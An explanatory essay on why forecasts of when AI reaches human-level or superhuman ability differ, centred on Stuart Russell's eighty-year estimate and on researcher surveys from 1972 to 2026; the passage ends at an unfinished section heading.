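# Why researchers' forecasts of AI timelines diverge, with Stuart Russell's eighty years as the reference point

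## What a forecast of AI timelines says

An AI timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, either as a single date or as a set of probabilities spread over dates. Researchers, company heads, survey teams and forecasting platforms publish such forecasts, and they disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, found that estimates for human-level AI had moved within five years from mid-century toward the near term. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now center on the 2030s, while the large survey of AI researchers available to the reviewers gave 2047.

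The spread between individuals is wider still. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, wrote of "my timeline of, say, eighty years" and called it more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. In *Will AI rule the world?*, an interview about the book, he told the journalist Harry de Quetteville that he knew serious, prominent researchers who thought there were only five years left. Counted from 2019, the two timelines end in 2099 and 2024. The five-year forecast can hardly be judged right or wrong, because Russell did not specify what the machines would be able to do by then or how likely his colleagues thought it.

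A complete forecast includes an event defined precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened, probabilities over dates, and the conditions under which those probabilities hold. Most quoted forecasts lack at least one of these. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. He complained that forecasters rarely defined their milestone precisely, and that he could not tell how to combine numbers that might refer to radically different things.

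### The event

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all intellectual work, but forecasters make this loose definition more precise in different ways. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which excludes manual work. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, includes robotic skill among its four conditions. In 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd objects that the Metaculus definition is too strict, because robotics lags behind, and also too loose, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most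 remote jobs.

A precise definition involves many choices, as Muehlhauser's own attempt shows. His machine has to match the median-skilled worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US government, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone interested in jobs could settle for 70% of occupations but would want the machine to cost no more than a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might consider only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, require 90th-percentile skill and ignore the cost. Each of these machines could reasonably be called AGI, and they could arrive in different decades.

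In a series of surveys, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about two milestones with more exact definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The team told respondents to ignore anything where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. In the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026, the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a press report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. One would expect the two dates to be closer, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

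Even careful readers confuse these labels. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used "HLMI" to mean a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar. Sarma and colleagues make two such mistakes in a report that language models largely drafted and researchers then checked. In one chapter, they attach Müller and Bostrom's definition to the results of Grace's survey. In the summary, they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although Grace's team had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

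Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) measures it against large organizations of humans rather than a single person. Alexander defines it as an AI that could advance technology by a subjective century in one year, given control of labs and factories. He gives it an even chance of arriving within ten years of AGI and a one-in-four chance of taking more than fifty. So one person can forecast AGI in 2034, which is Alexander's median, and superintelligence in the 2040s or later, and two people who give those two dates may not disagree. Russell gives his eighty years in a passage on superintelligence but compares them with surveys about human-level AI, so he may differ from the typical researcher partly because he is forecasting a different event.

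Todd's review has the same problem. It compares the years in which five groups give AGI a 25% chance, which are 2026 for the heads of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for the forecasting team Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers and 2047 for superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions). These years are not directly comparable, because the groups did not all use the same definition. 80,000 Hours lists the company heads' definition as unclear, the researchers answered about HLMI, and the other three groups used the Metaculus conditions. The superforecasters also answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, while the company heads' figure dates from January 2025.

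### What machines can do and what the economy uses

A machine's ability to do a job and its actual use in that job are also separate events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when firms build it into widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right.

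The length of the delay also has to be forecast. After American manufacturers began to adopt electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the electrical delay is at best a loose guide. Alexander gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten will. He starts from the personal computer, which took about twenty years, and shortens the figure because early AI has spread faster and because a capable AI could do much of its own installation. Most of the longer delays he allows for are due to regulation.

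He gives a median of only four years for the step from ordinary human-level AI to AI that surpasses the best human experts. If he is right, human-level AI will probably still be spreading through offices when the more capable AI arrives.

Survey designers try to keep deployment out of their questions. Grace and colleagues defined an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it in less than a year, if it chose to. But the team suspects that some respondents still read the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) as one about adoption.

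### Probabilities over dates

The cumulative probability *F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*) is the chance that the event happens by date *t*, where *T* is the date on which it happens. *F* cannot fall as *t* moves later, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The median date is the year in which *F* reaches 50%. The 10% and 90% dates are defined the same way, and the forecaster gives the event an 80% chance of happening between them.

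Take two invented forecasters, Ada and Ben, who agree on the event and share a median.

| | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2030 | 2055 | 2130 |
| Ben | 2050 | 2055 | 2062 |

Ada and Ben disagree about the near future even though their medians are the same. Ada gives a 10% chance that the event comes by 2030, and a 10% chance that it doesn't come before 2130. Ben's forecast doesn't reach 10% until 2050. If the event is dangerous, Ada wants precautions in place now, while Ben can put them off for a long time. A third forecaster with a 10% date of 2030 and a median of 2090 would look like the outlier judged by medians alone, but she would side with Ada on any decision about the next few years.

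Genewein and colleagues argue that when growth may be exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median may not be very informative for decisions. For a similar reason, Alexander publishes three points: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The gap from 2034 to 2045 is longer than the gap from 2027 to 2034. The later gap is usually longer because the event cannot arrive before today but can be delayed almost indefinitely. He attributes some of the probability after 2045 to a worry that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

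For a group of forecasts, "median" also means the middle of many people's answers. Müller and Bostrom asked the most-cited living AI scientists for the year by which they would give HLMI a 50% chance. In the figures Muehlhauser reproduces, the middle answer was 2050, but the average was 2072 because some respondents gave very late years.

Grace and colleagues combine answers in another way. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to them, a gamma distribution, which starts at zero years from now and can have a long tail on the late side. Then it averages the curves of all *n* respondents:

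$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which this averaged curve crosses 50%. The curve can show great uncertainty even if every respondent is certain. If half of them are certain of 2035 and the other half are certain of 2095, the average stays at 50% for the sixty years in between.

### Conditions

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. Grace's team, like Müller and Bostrom before them, asked respondents for HLMI dates on the assumption that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. A respondent who expects a devastating war could therefore answer 2045 while believing the real date is much later. The FAOL questions did not include this condition, which is another reason to be careful when comparing the HLMI and FAOL forecasts.

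Another common condition is that the event happens before some cutoff. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median of 2060. Her probability for AGI by 2060 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Her unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, which could be decades later. Quoting 2060 as "her date for AGI" leaves out the 30% chance she gives to AGI arriving after the century's end or never.

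Forecasters often don't state the condition. Muehlhauser listed developments that could upset any long-range forecast, including the end of Moore's law (the long-running growth in computer chips' power), societal collapse, and reluctance to continue developing AI because of safety fears. A forecaster who gives only a year may or may not have allowed for these, so two forecasters with the same view of the technology can give quite different years.

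### Four kinds of forecast

The five-year forecast that Russell passed on to de Quetteville is a public remark, of the kind researchers make in interviews or on panels. Such remarks usually come without a definition or a probability, and the striking ones are repeated most. Speakers may also have an interest in the answer. Todd points out that the heads of AI companies are selected for optimism about AI and that excitement helps them raise money. He still gives their views some weight, because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

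A survey answer is better specified, but the respondent may have spent only a minute on the question, and the wording can change the answer considerably. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The team does not know which version of the question is less distorted by this framing effect. Selection also matters. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the newest round because their employers publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

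A considered probability is one that somebody gives for a defined event after deliberation, as Alexander does. Standing panels aim at something similar. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, and it should not be hard to tell later who was closer.

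Considered probabilities can look more reasoned than they are. When Muehlhauser talked colleagues out of part of their argument, their overall date rarely changed, so he suspected that the date had never come from the argument. He also suspected that people with no real idea tend to choose something between 10 and 50 years, because a shorter forecast seems to need a visible path and a longer one feels overconfident. In 2016, his own 70% interval was 10 to 120 years.

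Some forecasts are model outputs, dates that somebody calculates from explicit assumptions, such as how fast computing power will grow and how much is needed to match a brain. A critic can change an assumption and run the calculation again, which isn't possible with a hunch. But the result is only as reliable as its inputs, and estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues report that Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model gave a median of about 2050, while analyses using newer data in models of this type give around 2030.

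The four kinds of forecast are not independent evidence. Muehlhauser thought that well-known extrapolations of computer hardware had probably shaped expert opinion for about fifteen years. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he mostly defers to the timelines of the AI Futures Project, a group that builds forecasting models. If a survey, an essay and a model all give the same decade, they may agree partly because the forecasters have read each other's work.

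## Stuart Russell's estimate of eighty years

Russell's figure started as an off-the-record answer at a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015. In chapter 3 of *Human Compatible*, *How Might AI Progress in the Future?*, he writes that people often ask him when superintelligent AI will arrive and that he usually refuses to answer. At the meeting he made an exception, suggesting that, barring a catastrophe, it would probably happen in his children's lifetime. They were still quite young, and he thought medical advances would probably give them much longer lives than many of the people at the meeting. By the time the book came out in 2019, his estimate had become eighty years.

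The original answer was more specific than most remarks of its kind. It named an event (superintelligent AI) and a condition (no catastrophe), and the word "probably" gave a rough probability. But it gave no date, because the time the children have left depends on their ages and how long people will live. A ten-year-old who lives to 90 has eighty years left, and a five-year-old who lives to 110 has 105. Russell does not explain how he chose eighty, and the word "say" in front of it suggests a round number. He also does not say whether the eighty years start in 2015 or 2019, so they could end in 2095 or 2099, though the difference hardly matters in an estimate this loose.

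### Davos, January 2015

Russell recalls that the meeting was under Chatham House rules, which forbid attributing remarks to anyone present, but he still began his answer with "Strictly off the record". Less than two hours later, he writes, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article that cited him by name, with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots and the headline "'Sociopathic' robots could overrun the human race within a generation". A generation is usually about thirty years, but Russell later interpreted the same answer as eighty years.

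Russell does not identify the session, and the best-documented candidate does not fit his description. That candidate is a panel the World Economic Forum organized with the Japanese broadcaster NHK on 22 January 2015. According to the Forum's official page for the panel, *A Brave New World?* (2015), Russell was one of the speakers and the session was on the record, with television cameras and a live webcast. The speakers therefore cannot have expected confidentiality. According to a blog post from the following month, *Stuart Russell -- The long-term future of AI* (2015), the other panelists were the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Anthony Goldbloom of the data company Kaggle, Hiroaki Nakanishi of Hitachi and Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch, and an NHK presenter moderated.

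Some accounts nevertheless have Russell answering "within my children's lifetime" at this panel. *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite* (Carter, 2015), which the news agency AFP published the same day, doesn't include that remark. It quotes Russell on robots that do the laundry, cars that drive themselves home, and autonomous weapons that would leave a human soldier about ten seconds to live on the battlefield. The omission is weak evidence that Russell didn't say it, because a short agency story leaves out most of an hour's discussion, although a reporter who heard a date for superintelligence might be expected to use it.

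Russell also led a discussion at another AI session that week, with three Berkeley colleagues, the roboticist Ken Goldberg and the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Robert Knight. Robohub's *Robotics, AI in the spotlight at #WEF15 World Economic Forum* (2015), a robotics news site's guide to the program, lists it among the sessions without television coverage. One of the announced topics was "the realities of artificial superintelligence", and someone in the audience could easily have asked when it would arrive. Youth Time's *Will machines overtake humans*, a brief magazine report from Davos, probably describes this session, since Russell, Gopnik and Goldberg all appear in it. The reporter paraphrases Russell as expecting robots to overtake humans "during the near future", which could mean even sooner than the generation reported in the *Telegraph*.

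There were therefore at least two occasions when Russell could have made the remark. If he remembers the confidentiality rule correctly, the occasion he describes in his book was not the televised panel. The Berkeley session is a better match, but no available account of it mentions Chatham House rules, and *Youth Time* named the speakers. Russell may also have meant a private meeting, or have misremembered the rules. It is unclear from the surviving accounts which occasion he meant, or whether he gave the same answer twice.

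The uncertainty matters less because Russell gave the same answer on other occasions. In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, the writer Martin Ford asked Russell whether he expected AGI in his own lifetime. Russell replied that when pressed he would sometimes say yes, in his children's lifetime. He called this "me hedging a bit", because life-extension technology could stretch that lifetime considerably. He told the journalist Danny Fortson much the same in a 2019 interview for *The Times* of London. Fortson himself added that this meant the next 70 or 80 years, and reported in the next paragraph that Russell admitted he was probably wrong.

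Russell had liked the phrase partly because it was flexible. Once he and others had converted it into a number of years, readers could compare the number with survey results and company announcements as if he had arrived at it in the same way.

### Why he usually refuses to give a date

*Human Compatible* gives three reasons for refusing to predict a date. One is that AI pioneers have been making confident predictions since the 1960s that turned out badly wrong. Another is that there is no clear threshold to put a date on. Machines already exceed people in some areas, and Russell expects superhuman systems for work such as biomedical research or corporate planning well before a completely general superintelligence. He thinks these partial systems will raise many of the same problems, so he does not consider the arrival of general superintelligence the most important date.

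His remaining reason is that the arrival of superintelligence is inherently unpredictable, because it depends on ideas nobody has had yet. He cites John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. McCarthy thought this would take between 5 and 500 years.

Russell's favorite example of how hard breakthroughs are to predict comes from nuclear physics. As he tells it in Ford's book, Ernest Rutherford expressed the consensus view on 11 September 1933 that nobody would ever be able to extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning, became annoyed and invented the nuclear chain reaction, about 16 hours after Rutherford's prediction. Russell concludes that it would be futile for him to give a numerical forecast for the breakthroughs that AGI requires.

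The story shows that a leading expert can fail to foresee a breakthrough only hours away, but not how often this happens. Russell chose it because it is such an extreme case. Many other experts have said "never" and have not yet been proved wrong. Szilard also had only an idea that morning, and Fortson points out that the atomic bombs fell on Japan twelve years later. Someone watching physics in 1933 could not have predicted the idea, but would have had years of warning before the weapon. Russell is less sure that AI would allow such a delay. If only one breakthrough were missing, he writes, superintelligent AI "in some form could arrive quite suddenly".

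Russell expected a long wait because he thought several breakthroughs were missing. In the book, he writes that this makes him "fairly confident that we have some breathing space", and he told de Quetteville that at least half a dozen significant steps were left. Szilard's example cannot explain his long forecast, because it is a reason to distrust long forecasts.

Russell said AI had to understand language well enough to build up knowledge from what it read. As a test, he proposed to Ford that a machine read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, giving derivations rather than multiple-choice answers. In *Human Compatible*, he doubted that any existing system could read all the documents available at the end of 1973 and work out how the impeachment proceedings against President Nixon would probably end. Researchers at the time were still working on machines that could pass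 school science tests, and he quoted a fourth-grade question about whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skate race.

The other large gap was planning over long periods. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could look 20 or 30 moves ahead. Russell pointed out to Ford that typing a paragraph takes tens of millions of commands to the muscles, so 20 or 30 steps at that level would cover only a few milliseconds. People manage because they plan in large units such as "fly back to Paris" and fill in the details later. Nobody knew how to make a machine invent such units.

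He did not think that bigger computers would help with any of this. He writes that charts extrapolating computing power to the level of the human brain are "meaningless", since a faster machine just gives the wrong answer more quickly. He even thought that a single team of the leading experts, with unlimited resources, would fail if asked to combine the best existing ideas. This was the main assumption behind his long timeline, and later events could test it.

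Russell was willing to give dates where he thought the obstacles were smaller. In the same chapter, he expects researchers to solve the core problems of warehouse robots that pick up varied objects "probably within a decade", followed by a very rapid rollout. When Ford asked in 2018 about driverless taxis that could take a passenger between any two places in Manhattan, Russell thought we would be lucky to have them in five years and it could well take longer. By January 2026, he was describing whole streets in San Francisco full of driverless cars. That isn't quite the service Ford asked about, but Russell's caution about five years looks reasonable.

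### A central estimate or an outer bound

Russell could have meant eighty years as a central estimate, the time by which he thought superintelligence had an even chance of arriving, or as an outer bound, the time by which he thought it very likely. If he meant an outer bound, anyone who quotes 2099 as the year he expected superintelligence is wrong by decades.

His wording in the book suggests that the eighty years is a central estimate. He calls it "my timeline" and immediately compares it with surveys in which most active researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. Those survey dates are central estimates, so if he was comparing the same kind of figure, his eighty years is one too.

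The answer Russell gave at the Forum sounds more like an outer bound. "Probably in my children's lifetime" assigns a probability to the whole period and leaves open when in that period the event will come, just as a forecast of probable rain this week doesn't predict rain on Sunday night. His remark to Ford about hedging also suggests that he had picked a long period to be cautious.

The difference between the readings can be worked out if one assumes, for simplicity, that superintelligence has the same chance *h* of arriving in every year in which it has not arrived yet. Let *p* be the probability that it arrives within eighty years. Then *h* and the median waiting time *m* follow from *p*:

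$$1-(1-h)^{80}=p \qquad\qquad m=80\cdot\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

| Probability within 80 years | Chance in each year | Median wait | Median date, counted from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.1% | about 61 years | 2080 |
| 80% | 2.0% | about 34 years | 2053 |
| 90% | 2.8% | about 24 years | 2043 |

This calculation is only an illustration, since Russell never made it and never said how probable "probably" was. His sentence about his children's lifetime is compatible with a median in the 2040s or in the 2080s.

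His comparison with his colleagues narrows the range. With a constant yearly chance, his median falls before 2050 if *p* is above roughly 83%, which would make him less conservative than the surveyed researchers. At 80% he would be about level with them. But he says he was "considerably" more conservative, so if the yearly chance is constant and he meant eighty years as an outer bound, it must be a weak bound, with a probability closer to 60% than to 90%.

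The constant yearly chance also fits badly with his own reasons for expecting a long wait. If AI instead needs six breakthroughs, one after the other, and the chance of making the next one is the same every year, an early arrival is very unlikely because all six would have to come quickly. The median waits for the same three probabilities become about 72, 57 and 49 years. Even the shortest ends in 2068, so Russell is more conservative than his colleagues whichever of the three probabilities he had in mind. If researchers can work on all six problems at once, the medians are up to about five years earlier. The choice of model therefore affects the median about as much as the choice of probability does, and Russell didn't specify either.

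One of his remarks to Ford suggests a shorter wait. He said the missing breakthroughs were comparable in magnitude to a dozen of those AI had seen in the previous sixty years. A dozen in sixty years is one every five years, and at that pace the half-dozen steps he mentioned to de Quetteville would take about thirty years, which is close to what his colleagues expected. The remark could also mean that the missing breakthroughs add up to a dozen, which would take sixty years at the same pace. But he thought the pace would probably be high from then on, given the money and talent coming into the field.

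Russell sees only a small gap between human-level AI, the subject of the surveys, and superintelligence, the subject of his own estimate. He told Ford that machines are very unlikely ever to be merely comparable to people, because once an AGI can read better than a kindergartner, it can read every book ever written and will know far more than any human. This is presumably why he gave the same children's-lifetime answer for superintelligence at the Forum and for AGI in Ford's book.

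The evidence suggests that in 2019 Russell's median was well after the middle of the century but somewhat before 2099. The main evidence against this is the estimate of one breakthrough every five years, which combines two loose remarks from different interviews. His recommendations did not depend on the date of his median. Just before explaining in *Human Compatible* why he thinks there is still some time, he argues that progress could come suddenly, so it would be prudent to prepare for that now.

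### Russell's forecasts in 2026

In January 2026, Russell told a German newspaper that AGI, by which he meant systems at least equal to humans in every dimension, would probably need new ideas beyond language models and the newer models that search through many possible chains of reasoning. His gut feeling was that these breakthroughs had about a 25% chance of coming before the AI investment bubble burst. Otherwise, he thought AI companies would be unable to deliver what they had promised their investors.

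This forecast is about which of two events comes first, so it gives no date for AGI and leaves out AGI that arrives after a crash. It is still hard to reconcile with the eighty years. In a February 2026 podcast, Russell estimated AI investment at around $3 trillion from 2026 to 2028, according to an unofficial summary, Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026). If the bubble lasts for those three years, the constant yearly chances in the table give AGI only a 3% to 8% chance of coming first. Even in the row with the earliest median, the bubble would have to last about ten years for that chance to reach 25%. So unless Russell expected the bubble to last that long, he had already shortened his timeline.

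His view of the obstacles had changed much less. In the same podcast, he held that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away and called the current approach "fundamentally impoverished". He argued that companies have been training ever larger circuits, which are networks of simple elements with adjustable connections, even though computer programs can express far more. He had made the same point to Ford eight years earlier, noting that nobody would write payroll software as a circuit. He also noted that current systems may need billions of examples to learn what a person can learn from four or five. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also thinks the field needs new ideas, but Russell insisted in the podcast that nobody can predict when they will come.

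A few months later, Russell gave a much shorter forecast. In the autumn of 2026, at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit, the investor Rajan Anandan asked him when AI would match or surpass human intelligence and decision-making. According to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, Russell answered that the world was one to four years away from AGI. That would be between 2027 and 2030, about as early as some heads of AI companies expect it. As evidence, he cited an OpenAI system that, by his account, had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics within a few days.

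The one-to-four-year forecast comes from a remark on stage that Mint paraphrased instead of quoting, and it has no probability attached. Russell may have been partly passing on what other people expect, as he did with the five-year forecast in 2019. But Mint presents the forecast as his own, and he supported it with his own example. It also fits what he said in other interviews that autumn. In *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he claimed that AI systems are already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he warned that models whose trained weights anyone can download might within a year be so capable that releasing them would be like handing out weapons to billions of people.

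Russell does not seem to have explicitly retracted the eighty-year estimate, but it reflects his view in 2019 at the latest, and several of his later statements have superseded it. If Mint's paraphrase is accurate, his estimate has changed by around seventy years over a seven-year period.

He could have changed his mind for either of two reasons. Researchers may have found some of the ideas he considered missing, as Szilard did in 1933. Or some of those ideas may have been unnecessary, and larger models trained on more data may have got further than he thought possible. His comments to ERR give some support to the second explanation. He said that the edition of the textbook he and Peter Norvig put together in 2019 already contained all the foundations of today's large language models, including how to build transformer networks (the design behind these models) and train them on enormous amounts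 of text. The book also printed some output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which he recalled as an interesting curiosity at the time, when nobody expected its statements to be true. He said that if he and Norvig updated the book now, they would first write that the models have grown.

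## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2026

Most of the evidence on whether Russell was more conservative than his colleagues comes from surveys of what they expected. In the oldest known survey on human-level AI, from 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. He asked how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The possible answers seem to have been 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years.

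*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reprints Michie's results as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. Nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace points out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that this is a longer wait than in almost all later surveys, where the median was 30 to 40 years. She adds that the coarse options may have exaggerated it, because someone who expected AI in 35 years had to round to 20 or 50.

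In 1972, 25 computer scientists expected machines to take more than 50 years to reach adult human level, and 18 expected it to take 20 years or less, so as a group they were already fairly cautious. The 18 were wrong, and the 25 were right unless one thinks that machines had reached that level by 2022.

The audience at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research was more cautious still. The organizers asked for the earliest date by which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said more than fifty years and another 50 said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave a median of 2045 for AI that does Nobel-level research. Opinion in the field had hardly changed in those three years, but the two audiences had different interests, and "every other aspect of human intelligence"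 is a very demanding condition.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to four groups. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of such a machine existing.

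| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median 50% date | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
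| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

The overall median of 2040 matches the median among attendees of the AGI conferences, who were the most willing to answer and supplied 42% of the responses. The other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later. The conference attendees were also far more confident that superintelligence would follow. This is a clear selection effect, because most people who attend a conference on AGI have already decided that it is worth working on.

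Müller and Bostrom also worried that skeptics would refuse to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI and a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They picked 28 non-respondents at random, pressed them by personal email, and got three more answers. Two came from the most-cited authors, and both gave earlier dates than that group's median. Three answers are far too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented, and someone as hostile as Dreyfus would probably have ignored the second email too.

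Respondents could also answer "never". Seven did so for the 50% date and 28, about one in six, for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, so their 90% date of 2075 is based only on respondents who gave a year.

### Surveys Russell could have read

Russell wrote in 2019 that most active researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. He could have had in mind Müller and Bostrom's survey or the 2016 survey that Grace's team reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The team wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which reports another expert survey, also describes one by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which experts were more cautious than non-experts. *Forecasting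 AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey conducted in 2019 but published too late for Russell's book. It had 296 respondents from the same two conferences, and their overall results did not differ significantly from those of 2016.

"Around the middle of the century" fits Müller and Bostrom's dates best, and 2061 is close. But the 2016 survey also asked a smaller group about full automation of labor (FAOL), and their 50% date was 122 years away, in about 2138. Russell's eighty years would look optimistic compared with that answer.

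Russell would also have looked less unusual if he had compared his eighty years with other forecasts of superintelligence, which both surveys asked about. The most-cited authors gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 and superintelligence a 50% chance within 30 years of HLMI, which suggests a median of roughly 2080. In the 2016 survey reported by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Added to that survey's HLMI median of 2061, this gives about 2091. Adding medians is only approximate, but the results are close to Russell's 2095 or 2099. Because he expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI almost immediately, his forecast was later than his colleagues' for human-level AI but close to theirs for superintelligence.

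### Every task and every occupation

The best-documented survey is the one Grace's team conducted in October 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues in the previous year, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Participants were randomly assigned questions, and 1,714 answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task, while 774 answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines can do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

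These dates are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task that people do, they can presumably do every occupation, because an occupation consists of tasks. FAOL should then come no later than HLMI, and for every date *t*:

$$P(\text{FAOL by } t)\;\ge\;P(\text{HLMI by } t)$$

The respondents forecast the opposite order. Their forecasts give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL less than 20%. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted himself. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had nearly the same opinions on average. The gap has appeared in every round of the survey.

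Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they mention several differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume no major disruption to science.

The size of this effect can be checked against figures from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data. When he repeats the original method, HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, while FAOL reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. Suppose that disruption is the only reason for the gap and that it prevents automation for good. By 2110, disruption would have to prevent a share *d* of the cases in which automation would otherwise have arrived, where

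$$0.8\,(1-d)=0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d=37.5\%$$

The same calculation gives at least 60% by 2051, when the probability is above 50% for HLMI but only 20% for FAOL. But the share prevented should grow over time, since a later arrival leaves more time for something to go wrong first. Temporary disruptions could produce the observed pattern, but only if respondents think science will more likely than not be interrupted in the next three decades. The condition may explain part of the gap, but hardly most of it.

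The FAOL respondents also had some preparation. They first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The team asked about all occupations only after that. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job will tend to give a late date. The HLMI question had no such steps, so respondents may have thought of a typical difficult task and forgotten that "every task" includes the hardest.

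Another result fits this explanation. The team asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then used that rate to project when it would get there. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. So the HLMI answers look like forecasts for a typical area of AI, although HLMI by definition requires even the last area to reach human level. Asking people to name the hardest task before they answer about HLMI would be an easy way to test this explanation.

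Some respondents may also have read the FAOL question as asking about adoption, although both questions instructed them to consider feasibility. Adoption delays would probably not explain the full 69-year gap anyway, since American factories needed two to four decades to benefit from electricity. The gap is not a product of the statistics either, because a large gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski lists, where the median respondent put the 50% date 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL.

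Question order is the most plausible of these explanations. If it is right, the FAOL respondents thought harder about what they were forecasting, yet Adamczewski finds that people quote the HLMI date far more often.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

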